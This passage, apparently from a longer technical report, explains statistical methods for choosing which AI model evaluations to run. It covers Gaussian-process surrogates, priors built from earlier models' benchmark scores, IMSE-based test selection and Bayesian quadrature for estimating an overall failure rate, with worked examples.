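Two prompts can be close in meaning but have very different probabilities of failure. Suppose one user asks the pharmacy chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with paracetamol, and another asks about ibuprofen with naproxen. The messages differ by one word, and their embeddings would be close. But the first combination is generally safe, so approving it would not be dangerous advice, while patients should normally avoid the second.

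In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) tested whether similarity to known failures helps find hidden ones. They ran 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, five times each on two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B. They then checked which of the prompts with no failures failed at least once in a separate set of 150 runs. For Qwen, 16% did. When they ranked these prompts by similarity to the nearest prompts that had already failed, the top tenth contained hidden failures at 2.4 times the average rate for Qwen and 1.7 times for Gemma.

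So semantic closeness carries only a little information about failure. Even for Qwen, three quarters of the hidden failures were outside the top tenth. The useful features also differed between the models. Putting the longest prompts first worked almost as well as semantic similarity for Gemma, but was worse than random for Qwen. Some of the imprecision may come from the grading, because the automated labels matched a human's on only 80% of 200 sampled responses.

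### Failures of more than one kind

Long (2025), in *Embracing Ambiguity*, objects to the smoothness of the GP itself. Suppose that at one setting every output is slightly harmful and scores 0.1, while at another, nine outputs in ten are harmless and score 0, and the tenth scores 1. Both settings average 0.1, so a GP fitted to the scores would make them look alike.

Long proposes a dependent Dirichlet process mixture. Each output belongs to one of several modes, each with its own distribution of harm scores, and the probability of each mode varies with the decoding settings (such as temperature), the prompt's features and the person judging the output. At an input x, the probability of mode k is

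$$\pi_k(x) = v_k(x)\prod_{h<k}\big(1-v_h(x)\big)$$

where each v lies between 0 and 1. Mode 1 takes a share v₁ of the probability, mode 2 takes a share v₂ of what is left, and so on. For example, if v₁ is 0.9 and v₂ is 0.8, the probabilities are 90% and 8%, with 2% left for the remaining modes.

Long compared the mixture with a GP only on an artificial surface with two settings and three built-in modes. The GP followed the smooth trends but missed the separate modes and often underestimated the worst outcomes, while the mixture recovered them. The surface was a mixture too, so the test favoured the mixture. Long also describes a study of an open language model with three decoding settings, but only in one paragraph, with no table of results or comparison with a GP. Adaptive sampling saved 40% of the evaluations on the artificial surface and 30% in the language-model study. A separate neural-network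 surrogate chose which evaluations to run, so the savings aren't evidence for the mixture.

The mixture is less useful for estimating a pass/fail failure rate, because S depends only on g(x), the total probability of failure at input x, not on which modes produce the failures. The modes matter more when the evaluator grades severity and cares about the worst outputs. The mixture also takes prompt features as inputs, so the evaluator still has to specify which prompts are alike.

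### Why distance weakens in high dimensions

Every surrogate based on distance has trouble when inputs have many coordinates. Take two random points in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Their squared distance averages d/6 with a standard deviation of √(7d/180), so the relative spread is

$$\frac{\sqrt{7d/180}}{d/6} \approx \frac{1.18}{\sqrt d}$$

Suppose each coordinate of a point is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. With two coordinates, one for each of two settings, the standard deviation of the squared distance between two points is 84% of its mean, so some pairs are much closer than others. With 3,072 coordinates, a common length for a large embedding, it is 2% of the mean, so every point is about equally far from every other.

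The kernel then gives nearly the same correlation to every pair. If that correlation is close to zero, the tests provide no information about other inputs, and the surrogate returns its prior mean for them. If it is higher, the surrogate predicts roughly the same failure rate everywhere, based on the average of all results. Choosing where to test has no advantage in either case.

Coverage becomes a problem at far fewer dimensions. With a length-scale of 0.3, about four values of each setting are enough to keep every configuration reasonably close to a test. That takes 64 combinations for three settings, 256 for four and about a million for ten.

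Real prompts are easier to handle than random points because their embeddings don't fill the whole space. Huang and colleagues compared four embedding models on StrategyQA, with 50 tests each. The error was 0.090 with a model that uses 384 coordinates, and 0.065 and 0.043 with two models that use 3,072. This was a small experiment on one benchmark, but it suggests that extra coordinates do no harm if they come with a better embedding. The number of independent directions in which the failure rate varies matters more than the number of coordinates, and the evaluator has to find those directions. Fitting a separate length-scale for each coordinate would find them in principle, but 200 results can't determine 3,072 length-scales, so the evaluator needs information from outside the evaluation budget.

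### Similarity from earlier models' scores

Results from earlier models are one such source. Huang and colleagues' method, ProEval, uses them to build the GP's prior.

The simplest case is a benchmark on which N earlier models have answered every question. Let y_ij be 1 if model i failed question j and 0 if it passed. The prior mean for a question is the fraction of earlier models that failed it, and the prior covariance between two questions is the sample covariance of their scores:

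$$\hat\mu(x_j) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_{ij}, \qquad \hat k(x_j,x_l) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^N \big(y_{ij}-\hat\mu(x_j)\big)\big(y_{il}-\hat\mu(x_l)\big)$$

An equivalent description gives each question a list of features, one per earlier model:

$$\phi(x_j) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N-1}}\big(y_{1j}-\hat\mu(x_j),\,\dots,\,y_{Nj}-\hat\mu(x_j)\big), \qquad \hat k(x_j,x_l) = \phi(x_j)^\top\phi(x_l)$$

This is a linear kernel, the simplest kind. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, so two questions count as similar if the same models failed them, whatever their wording.

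For example, suppose four earlier models answered three questions:

| Question | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Prior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fail | fail | pass | pass | 50% |
| B | fail | fail | pass | pass | 50% |
| C | pass | pass | pass | fail | 25% |

A new model fails question A. With a noise variance of 1/6, its predicted failure rate rises to 83% on both A and B, because the same models failed both. It falls to 8% on C, because the one model that failed C had passed A.

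The prediction for C is based on very little data. Two of the four models failed A and one failed C, so even if the failures were unrelated, the covariance would be negative half the time and positive the other half. The same problem appears in work on shortening benchmarks. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) also represents each question by earlier models' scores, and its method for selecting questions performs poorly when there are very few source models. *Learning More from Less* (2026) reports that with so few models, a question's average score is a more reliable feature than the full list of scores.

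The linear kernel also limits what the surrogate can learn. The entries in each feature list sum to zero, so N earlier models provide at most N − 1 independent directions. With 15 earlier models, 14 numbers describe every pattern of failure that the surrogate allows across a benchmark of 1,319 questions, which helps explain how a few tests can be enough for an accurate estimate. But if no earlier model failed a question, its features are all zero, and so are its prior mean and variance. The acquisition rule then assigns no value to testing it. Even if the evaluator tested it and the new model failed, the predicted failure rate would stay at zero. This is a serious defect if the evaluation is meant to catch new kinds of failure.

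### Prompts without a history

A prompt that no model has tried has no earlier scores, so Huang and colleagues pass a standard text embedding of it through a small neural network. The average of the network's outputs is the prior mean, and a Matérn kernel applied to the centred outputs gives the covariance. They train the network by maximising the marginal likelihood of all the earlier models' results, which tends to place prompts close together if models performed similarly on them.

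Tuning the embedding in this way reduced the error for Gemini 2.5 Flash on seven of nine benchmarks. It increased the error on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on DICES, where the task is to match human ratings of how safe a conversation is. When the benchmark was new and the tuning had to rely on other benchmarks, tuned embeddings beat random sampling on only four of the nine, while untuned embeddings beat random sampling on six.

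In a preliminary experiment, Huang and colleagues also transferred a prior from text to images. They learned it from DICES and used it with 15 tests on DIVE, a dataset of human safety ratings for generated images. The error was 0.055 with the transfer and 0.111 without it. Both datasets contain human safety judgements, so the result is little evidence of whether priors transfer between less closely related tasks.

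They also tried adding the model's reasoning trace, the working it writes before its answer, to the features. One version appended the trace to the question before embedding it, and the other embedded the two separately and took a weighted average. The table gives the errors for Gemini 2.5 Flash after testing 1% of each benchmark, without tuning.

| Benchmark | Question only | Trace appended | Embeddings averaged |
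|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 0.128 | 0.099 | 0.071 |
| GSM8K | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.009 |
| MMLU (professional law) | 0.080 | 0.272 | 0.104 |
| SVAMP | 0.083 | 0.213 | 0.063 |
| ToxicChat | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.001 |
| Jigsaw | 0.048 | 0.081 | 0.029 |
| DICES | 0.178 | 0.084 | 0.177 |

Averaging the embeddings helped on six of the seven benchmarks, though only negligibly on DICES. Appending the trace helped on three but more than tripled the error on the law questions. Both methods require running the model on every candidate input to get its trace. This could be worthwhile if human grading is the main expense, but it defeats the purpose if the main expense is running an agent for five hours.

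### When the history misleads

ProEval's prior and Huang and colleagues' proof that the estimate is unbiased both depend on the assumption that the new model's failure function comes from the same distribution as the earlier models'. To test the effect of an unsuitable history, they built priors for GSM8K from every pair of source models. The worst pairs produced errors up to 100 times as large as the best, and the best pair differed between the two target models. With only two source models, the linear kernel has a single direction, so this result is closer to a worst case than to a typical risk.

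Their remedy is to use only earlier models that behave like the target. They take each model's question-by-question scores on other benchmarks, compress them into a few dimensions, and fit a Gaussian mixture to sort the models into clusters. The prior uses only the earlier models in the target's cluster. If there are fewer than three, the method gives no estimate. They tried this and several alternatives on 78 combinations of a target model and a benchmark.

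| Source models | Abstentions | Mean error | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All earlier models | 0 | 0.0277 | 0.0131 |
| Same cluster | 0 | 0.0394 | 0.0125 |
| Same cluster, at least three models | 17 | 0.0274 | 0.0109 |
| All, if one correlates at 0.7 or more with the target | 42 | 0.0170 | 0.0120 |

Clustering alone gave a higher mean error than using every model. Abstaining lowered the error by excluding 17 cases that had an average error of about 0.08, but this only matched the result of using every model, which gave an estimate in all 78 cases, including the hard ones. The evidence for the abstention rule is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the clusters.

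The filter also requires the target model's results on other benchmarks. A newly trained model may have none, in which case ProEval uses all the earlier models. If the target is unusual, the estimate can be far less accurate than one from random sampling. For example, the clustering identified Gemma 3 12B as an outlier. With 1% of GSM8K's questions, the estimate of its error rate using the prior based on earlier scores was off by 30 percentage points, while random sampling was off by 6 on average.

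### New generations of models

Unusual targets are likely to come from new model generations, because developers change the training to change the behaviour. Huang and colleagues' results are mixed. On DICES, the score-based prior was off by 18 points for Gemini 3 Flash, three times the error of random sampling, but by only about 1 point for GPT-5.2.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a more direct test on 27 models. The prediction for each model used only models released before it. Adding results from a few benchmarks on the new model improved the predictions more than adding more historical models did.

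A score-based prior is least reliable on questions where all the earlier models got the same result. For example, if the prior for AISI's hardest network were learned only from models that never succeeded there, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, it would put the success rate at zero with no uncertainty, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes would not change that estimate.

An evaluator can catch large errors in the surrogate's estimate by spending part of the budget on random tests of the new model and comparing the measured failure rate with that estimate. A failure rate measured from fifty such tests has a standard error of at most 7 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a 30-point error like the one for Gemma 3 12B, but not an error of 2 or 3 points.

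## Integrated mean-squared error: choosing tests to map the whole space

Once an evaluator has settled on a kernel, the surrogate's posterior variance v_n(x) shows how uncertain the failure rate still is at each input. The integrated mean-squared error (IMSE) averages this variance over the input space:

$$\mathrm{IMSE}_n = \int v_n(x)\,w(x)\,dx$$

The weights w(x) integrate to 1. Uniform weights suit an evaluator who wants to estimate g equally well everywhere, while setting w(x) = p(x) makes accuracy matter most where usage is heaviest. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (Hvarfner, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) leaves the choice of weights to subject experts and uses uniform weights when there is no prior knowledge.

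If the surrogate is right, v_n(x) is the expected squared error of its prediction at x, so the square root of the IMSE is the typical error of the map, with or without usage weights. The IMSE measures errors at individual inputs, but these errors can cancel in the overall failure rate S, so estimating S needs a different rule.

### The gain from one more test

Suppose the evaluator is considering a test at input t. Its result will be informative about g(x) only if g(x) and g(t) are still correlated after the first n tests. Their posterior covariance is

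$$c_n(x,t) = k(x,t) - k_n(x)^\top (K+N)^{-1} k_n(t)$$

which equals the posterior variance when x = t. After n tests, g still has a joint normal distribution, with c_n in place of the kernel. The formula for a single test therefore applies again:

$$v_{n+1}(x) = v_n(x) - \frac{c_n(x,t)^2}{v_n(t)+\sigma_n^2}$$

Here σ_n² is the noise variance of the proposed test. Averaging the last term over the input space gives the gain, which is the amount by which the test would lower the IMSE:

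$$\mathrm{gain}(t) = \frac{\int c_n(x,t)^2\,w(x)\,dx}{v_n(t)+\sigma_n^2}$$

The numerator is large when g(t) is strongly correlated with the failure rate at many other inputs. Because the covariance is squared, its sign doesn't matter, and an input with half the covariance contributes a quarter as much. The denominator is the variance of the result, so more noise reduces the gain.

The earlier temperature example had 20 runs at 0.2, a prior variance of 0.01 and a length-scale of 0.3. With uniform weights, the IMSE after those runs is 0.0080, a typical error of 8.9 percentage points. A second test with the same noise variance would lower the IMSE most at temperature 0.7, to 0.0060, a typical error of 7.7 points. If the weights instead follow usage, and 95% of usage is below 0.3 as in the first section's example, the best second test is at about 0.12, where it would lower the IMSE about seven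 times as much as a test at 0.7.

### Testing where the variance is largest

A simpler rule is to test wherever v_n(t) is largest, which requires no integral. Researchers call this active learning MacKay, after David MacKay. The rule approximately maximises the entropy of the design, a measure of how unpredictable its results are as a group. *Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes* (Krause, Singh and Guestrin, 2008) lists it among the common strategies for placing sensors.

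Its weakness is that it favours the edges of the input space. In the temperature example, it would put the second test at 1.0, the top of the range and the point farthest from 0.2. The variance there is only 3% higher than at 0.7, but the gain is 40% smaller, because a test at 1.0 is informative only about lower temperatures, while a test at 0.7 is informative about temperatures on both sides.

With more settings, a larger share of the space is near an edge. *Sequential Design with Mutual Information for Computer Experiments (MICE)* (Beck and Guillas, 2014) reports that on a regular grid with ten values per setting, 59% of the points are on the boundary with four settings and 74% with six. A rule that favours edges could therefore use up a budget of 200 tests without reaching the middle.

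Beck and Guillas also compared the rules on a surface drawn from a two-dimensional GP. Maximum variance gave larger prediction errors than the rule based on average variance, partly because most of its tests were on the boundary while the surface varied a lot in the interior. Both rules did better than random sampling.

Avoiding the edges can be a mistake if the failures are there. Hvarfner and colleagues tried several rules on a tuning problem with 20 or 40 settings and found that almost all the best solutions were near the boundary. A rule based on average variance tends not to explore that region at first. They were trying to find an optimum rather than map the whole space, but an AI agent may well be most dangerous at an extreme setting, such as the highest temperature or the longest time limit. An evaluator who suspects this can give such settings more weight in w(x) or deliberately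 test a few of them.

### An example with five inputs

The two rules can disagree even when the space has no edges. Suppose an agent has five configurations, A to E, each with weight 0.2. Variances are in units of 0.01, so a variance of 1 corresponds to a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Each test has a noise variance of 0.2, which requires about 45 runs if the failure rate is near 10%.

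A and D each have variance 1, and their covariance is −0.8, perhaps because earlier models that failed on one tended to pass on the other. B and C each have variance 0.9, with a covariance of 0.6. E has variance 1.2. All other covariances are zero.

| Test | Variance | Sum of squared covariances | Variance plus noise | Gain in IMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or D | 1.0 | 1² + 0.8² = 1.64 | 1.2 | 0.2 × 1.64 / 1.2 = 0.273 |
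| B or C | 0.9 | 0.9² + 0.6² = 1.17 | 1.1 | 0.2 × 1.17 / 1.1 = 0.213 |
| E | 1.2 | 1.2² = 1.44 | 1.4 | 0.2 × 1.44 / 1.4 = 0.206 |

The maximum-variance rule picks E because its failure rate is the most uncertain. IMSE picks A or D and ranks E last, because testing E gives information only about E. Testing A would reduce the variance of A from 1 to 0.17 and that of D from 1 to 0.47, even though nobody has run D.

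The choice is sensitive to the weights. If E accounts for 30% of usage and the other four configurations for 17.5% each, the gain is 0.31 for E and 0.24 for A, so IMSE picks E too.

The IMSE rule's advantage also shrinks quickly here. The IMSE starts at 1.0. After two tests, it is 0.514 under the IMSE rule, which picks A and then B (or their partners), and 0.521 under the maximum-variance rule, which picks E and then A. After three tests, both rules have chosen E and one configuration from each pair, so their IMSEs are equal.

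Mutual information is another alternative to maximum variance. Beck and Guillas describe a version that scores t by the variance there given the tests so far, divided by the variance there given every other untested input. The ratio is high if t is uncertain now but the rest of the space would nearly determine it. For noise-free tests of the five configurations, the ratio is 2.8 for A or D, 1.8 for B or C and 1.0 for E, the same ranking as under IMSE. Two candidates that are very close together nearly determine each other, so their denominators are almost zero and both score highly wherever the existing tests are. Beck and Guillas fix this by adding artificial noise to the denominator.

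### Computing the average

For a finite list of prompts or configurations, the integral is just a sum. The evaluator keeps a matrix C of the posterior covariances between all the inputs on the list and gives each input j the score

$$\mathrm{gain}(j) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,C_{ij}^2}{C_{jj}+\sigma_n^2}$$

After choosing input j, the evaluator subtracts C_ij C_lj / (C_jj + σ_n²) from every entry C_il of C. For the 5,694 AIRBench prompts that Broadwater and Broadwater tested, C would have 32 million entries, few enough to fit easily in a laptop's memory.

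Numeric settings can take infinitely many values, so the evaluator needs another method. Binois and colleagues rewrite the IMSE so that all of its integrals involve only the kernel. The posterior variance is k(x, x) minus the product k_n(x)ᵀ(K + N)⁻¹k_n(x), which is a single number. A single number equals its own trace (the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries), and moving the first factor inside a trace to the end leaves the trace unchanged. The product is therefore the trace of (K + N)⁻¹k_n(x)k_n(x)ᵀ. Only the last two factors depend on x, so the integral applies to them alone:

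$$\mathrm{IMSE}_n = E - \mathrm{tr}\big[(K+N)^{-1}W\big]$$

$$E=\int k(x,x)\,w(x)\,dx, \qquad W_{ij} = \int k(x_i,x)\,k(x,x_j)\,w(x)\,dx$$

For some kernels, these integrals have exact formulas. With the squared exponential, one setting between 0 and 1, and uniform weights,

$$W_{ij} = \sigma_f^4\sqrt{\pi}\,\ell\; e^{-(x_i-x_j)^2/4\ell^2}\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt2\,(1-m)}{\ell}\right)-\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt2\,m}{\ell}\right)\right]$$

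where m is the midpoint of x_i and x_j, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the temperature example, the only test is at 0.2, so W is the single number 0.000044. Dividing by K + N = 0.022 gives 0.0020, and subtracting that from the prior variance of 0.01 gives the IMSE of 0.0080.

Binois and colleagues give formulas for the squared exponential and three Matérn kernels, including the 5/2. With the inverse matrix and W already stored, scoring a new candidate takes a number of operations proportional to n², not n³. They also derive the gradient of the criterion, so a standard optimiser can search for the best t. The criterion often has several local optima, so the search should start from several places.

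The evaluator can instead replace the integral with an average over a set of reference points. Machine-learning researchers call this active learning Cohn, after David Cohn, who proposed such a criterion for neural networks in 1994. The average approximates the uniform IMSE if the reference points are spread uniformly, and the usage-weighted version if the evaluator draws them from p(x). This method works with any kernel. Sauer and colleagues prefer it when they average over many sampled length-scales and noise levels, because each sample changes the kernel, so the stored integrals can't be reused.

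Computing the sum takes more computation than using maximum variance. By Beck and Guillas's count, choosing the 200th test from 1,000 candidates with 1,000 reference points takes about 40 billion operations if the evaluator reuses one inverse matrix, and about 8 trillion if every combination of candidate and reference point needs a new one. A laptop can do 40 billion operations in seconds.

### The Hilbert-space approximation

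Zhu and Li offer a third option, which is an approximate formula for many more kernels. They rescale each setting to run from −B to B and write the kernel as a sum of m sine waves on a wider interval, from −L to L:

$$k(x,x') \approx \sum_{j=1}^{m} s_j\,\phi_j(x)\,\phi_j(x'), \qquad \phi_j(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt L}\,\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi j\,(x+L)}{2L}\right)$$

The coefficient s_j is the kernel's spectral density at the frequency of wave j, which measures how much of that frequency the kernel contains. Products of sine waves have simple integrals, so the numerator of the gain has an exact formula for any kernel with a known spectral density. The sum replaces the kernel only where needed to compute the integral, and the rest of the calculation uses the original kernel.

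The approximation has two sources of error. First, every sine wave is zero at the ends of the interval, −L and L, which distorts the kernel nearby. The distortion in the region of interest shrinks exponentially as L grows. Second, the approximation uses only m waves. For the squared exponential kernel, the bound on this error also falls exponentially as m grows. For Matérn kernels it falls more slowly, but with the 5/2 kernel, doubling m still divides the bound by 32. Zhu and Li extend these bounds to the gain itself for Matérn kernels.

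Without noise, the denominator of the gain approaches zero near an existing test, which makes the gain numerically unstable there. Zhu and Li therefore require the distance between each new test and every existing one to be at least a fixed fraction of the largest gap in the design. Noisy pass/fail tests do not have this problem, and the rule would prevent repeating a test even when that is the best choice.

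Zhu and Li tried their method on artificial functions with one or two inputs. With one input, they went from 100 tests to 500, and the method was about as accurate as both Binois and colleagues' exact formula and an evenly spread design. With two inputs, they went from 500 tests to 2,000, and it was more accurate than both. The advantage over the exact formula probably came from the separation rule or from differences in how the two programs search for the best candidate, since a better approximation could at most match the exact formula.

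These results are only weak evidence about evaluations with more settings. The method needs m waves for each setting and every combination of waves across settings. With 20 waves per setting, there are 400 combinations for two settings, 160,000 for four and 64 million for six. The budgets were also several times larger than most evaluators of AI agents could afford. The method could suit an evaluation with one or two numeric settings and an unusual kernel, but for prompts, the sum over a list is already exact.

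### A design that ignores the results

If the kernel and noise variances stay fixed, the posterior variance does not depend on the results y, and so the gain does not either. An evaluator could therefore choose all 200 inputs before running the model once.

This also means that a surprising result doesn't lead the IMSE rule to choose more tests nearby. Suppose the model fails none of its runs at temperature 0.6 and all of them at 0.8. An evaluator would naturally want to test 0.7, but the IMSE rule gives that temperature no extra priority. The failures change the predictions of a GP with fixed parameters, but its uncertainty between the two temperatures is the same as if the model had passed both tests.

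With a stationary kernel and uniform weights, the rule puts the next test in a large gap between existing tests, with some adjustment near the edges of the input space. The result closely resembles a space-filling design, which spreads tests evenly without using a surrogate. *Augmenting a simulation campaign for hybrid computer model and field data experiments* describes this as the usual outcome when a criterion measures variance over the whole input space. Spreading tests evenly is inefficient if the failure rate is flat in one region and changes quickly in another. The remedy is a surrogate that can represent that difference.

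IMSE still has advantages over an evenly spread design. It accounts for usage weights, tests the evaluator has already run, noise that varies from input to input, and the length-scale of each setting. For example, if the failure rate changes slowly with temperature and quickly with the number of tools, the rule uses few temperatures and many different numbers of tools.

Test results affect the design mainly by changing the estimates of those length-scales. An evaluator who refits the kernel after each test may find that temperature hardly matters, and the rule will then stop spreading tests along it. When Beck and Guillas tried a mutual-information rule on a standard two-dimensional test function, re-estimating the length-scales during the experiment gave much lower prediction error than using simple guesses made in advance. Binois and colleagues say there is ample evidence that choosing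 tests sequentially can be much better than fixing the whole design in advance using poor parameters, and is no worse than fixing it using good ones.

Results can also affect the design if the evaluator estimates the noise variance of pass/fail tests from the data, because that estimate changes as failures appear. With a logistic or probit link, the posterior variance itself depends on the results, so a plan made in advance is only approximate.

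### The first tests

The rule needs a kernel to choose tests, but the evaluator needs test results to fit the kernel. Sauer and colleagues call this a chicken-or-egg problem. This is one reason the sequential loop starts with a small space-filling design, which doesn't depend on the kernel.

A common choice is a Latin hypercube. For 20 tests, it divides the range of each setting into 20 equal slices and puts exactly one test in each slice of every setting. Even if only one of four settings matters, the evaluator has tried 20 different values of it, whereas a grid of 16 tests would have tried only two. Some Latin hypercubes still leave tests bunched together, so a maximin Latin hypercube is chosen to make the closest pair of tests as far apart as possible. *Design of Computer Experiments for Optimization, Estimation of Function Contours* (2016) uses a 20-run maximin design as its example for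 a simulator of the power turbines can extract.

Prompts have no slices, but an evaluator who has learned a kernel from earlier models' scores can use the IMSE rule from the first test. With uniform weights, a stationary kernel and no data, the rule places the first test at the centre of the space. Under the maximum-variance rule, all locations tie for the first test because the variance is the same everywhere.

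Even coverage can be a poor way to learn the kernel. In the earlier example of five scores at temperatures 0.2 apart, the evaluator could not distinguish a rapidly changing failure rate from noise. Two tests close together would have helped, but a design that keeps tests apart never includes them.

Hvarfner and colleagues compared several ways of handling this. One rule minimised average variance, as IMSE does. Another, BALD, chose the tests that were most informative about the kernel's parameters. Their own rule, HIPE, adds the expected information about predictions to the expected information about parameters, and gives the latter more weight when knowing the parameters would improve the predictions more. They ran each rule for four batches of 16 tests on noisy functions with 6 to 12 inputs. Some of the functions were artificial, and others were GP models of how a neural network's performance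 depends on its training settings.

The average-variance rule predicted well but had less reliable error bars. BALD clustered its tests too much to predict as well, though its error bars were reliable. HIPE was among the top two on both measures, and random and space-filling designs were generally far behind. An evaluator with 64 tests and several settings of unknown importance could therefore benefit from a better initial design than a Latin hypercube. HIPE takes more computation, but this matters little when the tests are expensive.

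### Running tests in batches

Two hundred five-hour agent runs would take six weeks one at a time. If the evaluator can run ten agents at once, it can finish them in 20 batches, which takes a little over four days.

Filling a batch with the inputs that have the highest gains often produces redundant tests. In the five-input example, A and D have the two highest gains, at 0.273 each. Testing both would lower the IMSE by only 0.344, because testing A already removes much of the uncertainty about D. Testing A and B would lower it by 0.486.

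Since the variance doesn't depend on the results, the evaluator can choose A, update the variances as though the test had already happened, and then choose the next input. After ten choices, the evaluator runs all ten tests, refits the kernel and starts the next batch. With fixed parameters, this gives the same tests as waiting for each result. The only drawback is that the length-scales and noise variances are up to nine tests out of date.

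Choosing tests one by one may not give the best batch, because the best first test may not belong to the best set of ten. But searching for all the tests together is much harder. For an agent with four numeric settings, choosing ten tests together means searching over 40 numbers, with many local optima, and choosing a full budget of 200 tests means searching over 800. Binois and colleagues note that, under certain conditions and with known parameters, the one-by-one method comes close to the best joint design.

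Fu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Batch Sequential Design by Stein Variational Gradient Descent*, avoid the joint search in a different way. They turn the acquisition rule into a probability density that is higher where the score is higher, then move a group of points until the group approximates that density. Each move pulls the points towards high scores while pushing them away from each other.

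Fu and colleagues first tried maximum variance with a stationary GP on a two-dimensional test function, starting with ten tests and adding three batches of ten. The density was almost flat, so the rule barely favored any location over another. By the second batch, some new points overlapped with existing tests because only the score kept them apart. Adding a penalty for being close to an existing test removed most of the overlap.

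They then compared methods on six test functions with two to eight inputs, this time using a surrogate that allows for uneven variation. Each method started with 20 tests and added 80, either one at a time or in batches of ten. With the penalty, the batch method was about as accurate as choosing one test at a time. It was better on two functions and slightly worse on the most uneven one, where updating the surrogate after every test helps to identify the flat areas. That small loss is probably worth accepting when each result takes hours.

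## Choosing tests to estimate the overall failure rate

Errors at different inputs can cancel in the overall failure rate S, so an evaluator who needs only S can skip some of the tests that a map would require. In the five-configuration example, before any testing, the typical error at one configuration is 10 percentage points, but the standard deviation of S is only 4.3 points.

### Bayesian quadrature

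Quadrature means calculating an integral numerically, and S is an integral. Bayesian quadrature puts a prior on the unknown function, updates it with the test results, and works out what the updated distribution implies for the integral. *Bayesian Quadrature*, a survey by Mahsereci and Karvonen (2026), credits Persi Diaconis and Anthony O'Hagan with popularising the method in the late 1980s.

Under a GP, the values of g are jointly normal, and S is a weighted sum of them, so S is normal too. Its mean is the weighted average of the surrogate's predictions. Its variance adds up the posterior covariances of every pair of inputs, weighted by how often both occur:

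$$E[S] = \int m_n(x)\,p(x)\,dx, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[S] = \iint c_n(x,x')\,p(x)\,p(x')\,dx\,dx'$$

Substituting the posterior formulas gives

$$E[S] = \int \mu(x)\,p(x)\,dx + z^\top (K+N)^{-1}(y-\mu_n)$$

$$\mathrm{Var}[S] = V_0 - z^\top (K+N)^{-1} z$$

Here V₀ is the prior variance of S, and z is the vector of prior covariances between S and the value of g at each tested input x_i, with entries z_i = ∫ k(x, x_i) p(x) dx.

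In the temperature example, 8 of 20 runs failed at temperature 0.2. Suppose again that 95% of usage is spread evenly below 0.3 and the rest evenly above it. Then V₀ is 0.00868, z is 0.00920, and

$$E[S] = 0.10 + \frac{0.00920}{0.022}\,(0.40-0.10) \approx 0.225$$

$$\mathrm{Var}[S] = 0.00868 - \frac{0.00920^2}{0.022} \approx 0.0048$$

The estimated failure rate is 22.5%, and its standard deviation has fallen from 9.3 points to 7.0.

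With the noise variance fixed, the standard deviation would also be 7.0 points if all 20 runs had failed. This error bar comes from the prior, whereas the standard error of a random sample comes from the scatter of the results. Mahsereci and Karvonen stress that the two are different in character. If the kernel overstates how similar the inputs are, the error bar will be too narrow, and this can't be detected from the formula. Mahsereci and Karvonen consider some mismatch between the prior and the function inevitable outside toy examples.

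The estimate is the prior mean plus a weighted sum of the differences between the results and their prior means, with weights (K + N)⁻¹z. Some familiar rules have the same form. For example, the trapezoidal rule, which joins the data points with straight lines and measures the area underneath, is Bayesian quadrature with a Brownian-motion kernel. For noise-free tests, the weights can also be justified without treating g as random, because they give the smallest worst-case error over a class of functions defined by the kernel. This guarantee covers only functions in that class, so it also depends on choosing a suitable kernel. Tests of AI models are usually noisy, but Mahsereci and Karvonen found that researchers working on Bayesian quadrature have paid little explicit attention to noise.

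### What one more test adds

A test at t reduces the covariance between g(x) and g(x') by

$$\frac{c_n(x,t)\,c_n(x',t)}{v_n(t)+\sigma_n^2}$$

Averaging this over both x and x' gives the reduction in the variance of S. The numerator splits into two identical integrals, one over x and one over x', so

$$\mathrm{gain}_S(t) = \frac{\left(\int c_n(x,t)\,p(x)\,dx\right)^2}{v_n(t)+\sigma_n^2}$$

This rule differs from the IMSE rule with usage weights only in that it averages the covariances before squaring, instead of squaring each one before averaging. The table adds the new gain to the five-configuration example, where each configuration has weight 0.2, the noise variance is 0.2 and variances are in units of 0.01.

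| Test | Gain in IMSE | Sum of covariances | Gain for S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or D | 0.273 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | (0.2 × 0.2)² / 1.2 = 0.0013 |
| B or C | 0.213 | 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 | (0.2 × 1.5)² / 1.1 = 0.082 |
| E | 0.206 | 1.2 | (0.2 × 1.2)² / 1.4 = 0.041 |

The IMSE rule's first choice, A, is now the worst by a wide margin, because testing it reveals a lot about A and D separately but almost nothing about their average. Suppose the failure rate measured at A is 10 points higher than expected. The surrogate raises its prediction for A by 8.3 points and lowers its prediction for D by 6.7, so the estimate of S rises by only 0.3 points. The same surprise at B raises the predictions for both B and C, and the estimate of S rises by 2.7 points.

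The average of the squared covariances equals the square of their average plus their variance across inputs. The IMSE rule counts this variance as a benefit because it reflects what a test reveals about differences between inputs. Those differences matter for making a map but not for estimating S.

The rule for S picks B and E (or C and E) as the first two tests, which leaves S with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The standard deviation would be 3.2 points under the IMSE rule, which picks A and B, and 3.8 under the maximum-variance rule, which picks E and A. But the map is less accurate under the rule for S, with an IMSE of 0.581 after testing B and E, compared with 0.514 after A and B.

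The two rules differ much less when all the covariances are positive. In the temperature example with usage spread evenly from 0 to 1, the second test goes at about 0.63 instead of 0.7, and the standard deviation of S is 5.3 points either way. An evaluator with one or two smooth numeric settings can therefore use either rule. The choice matters more with a kernel learned from earlier models' scores, because that kernel can contain large negative covariances.

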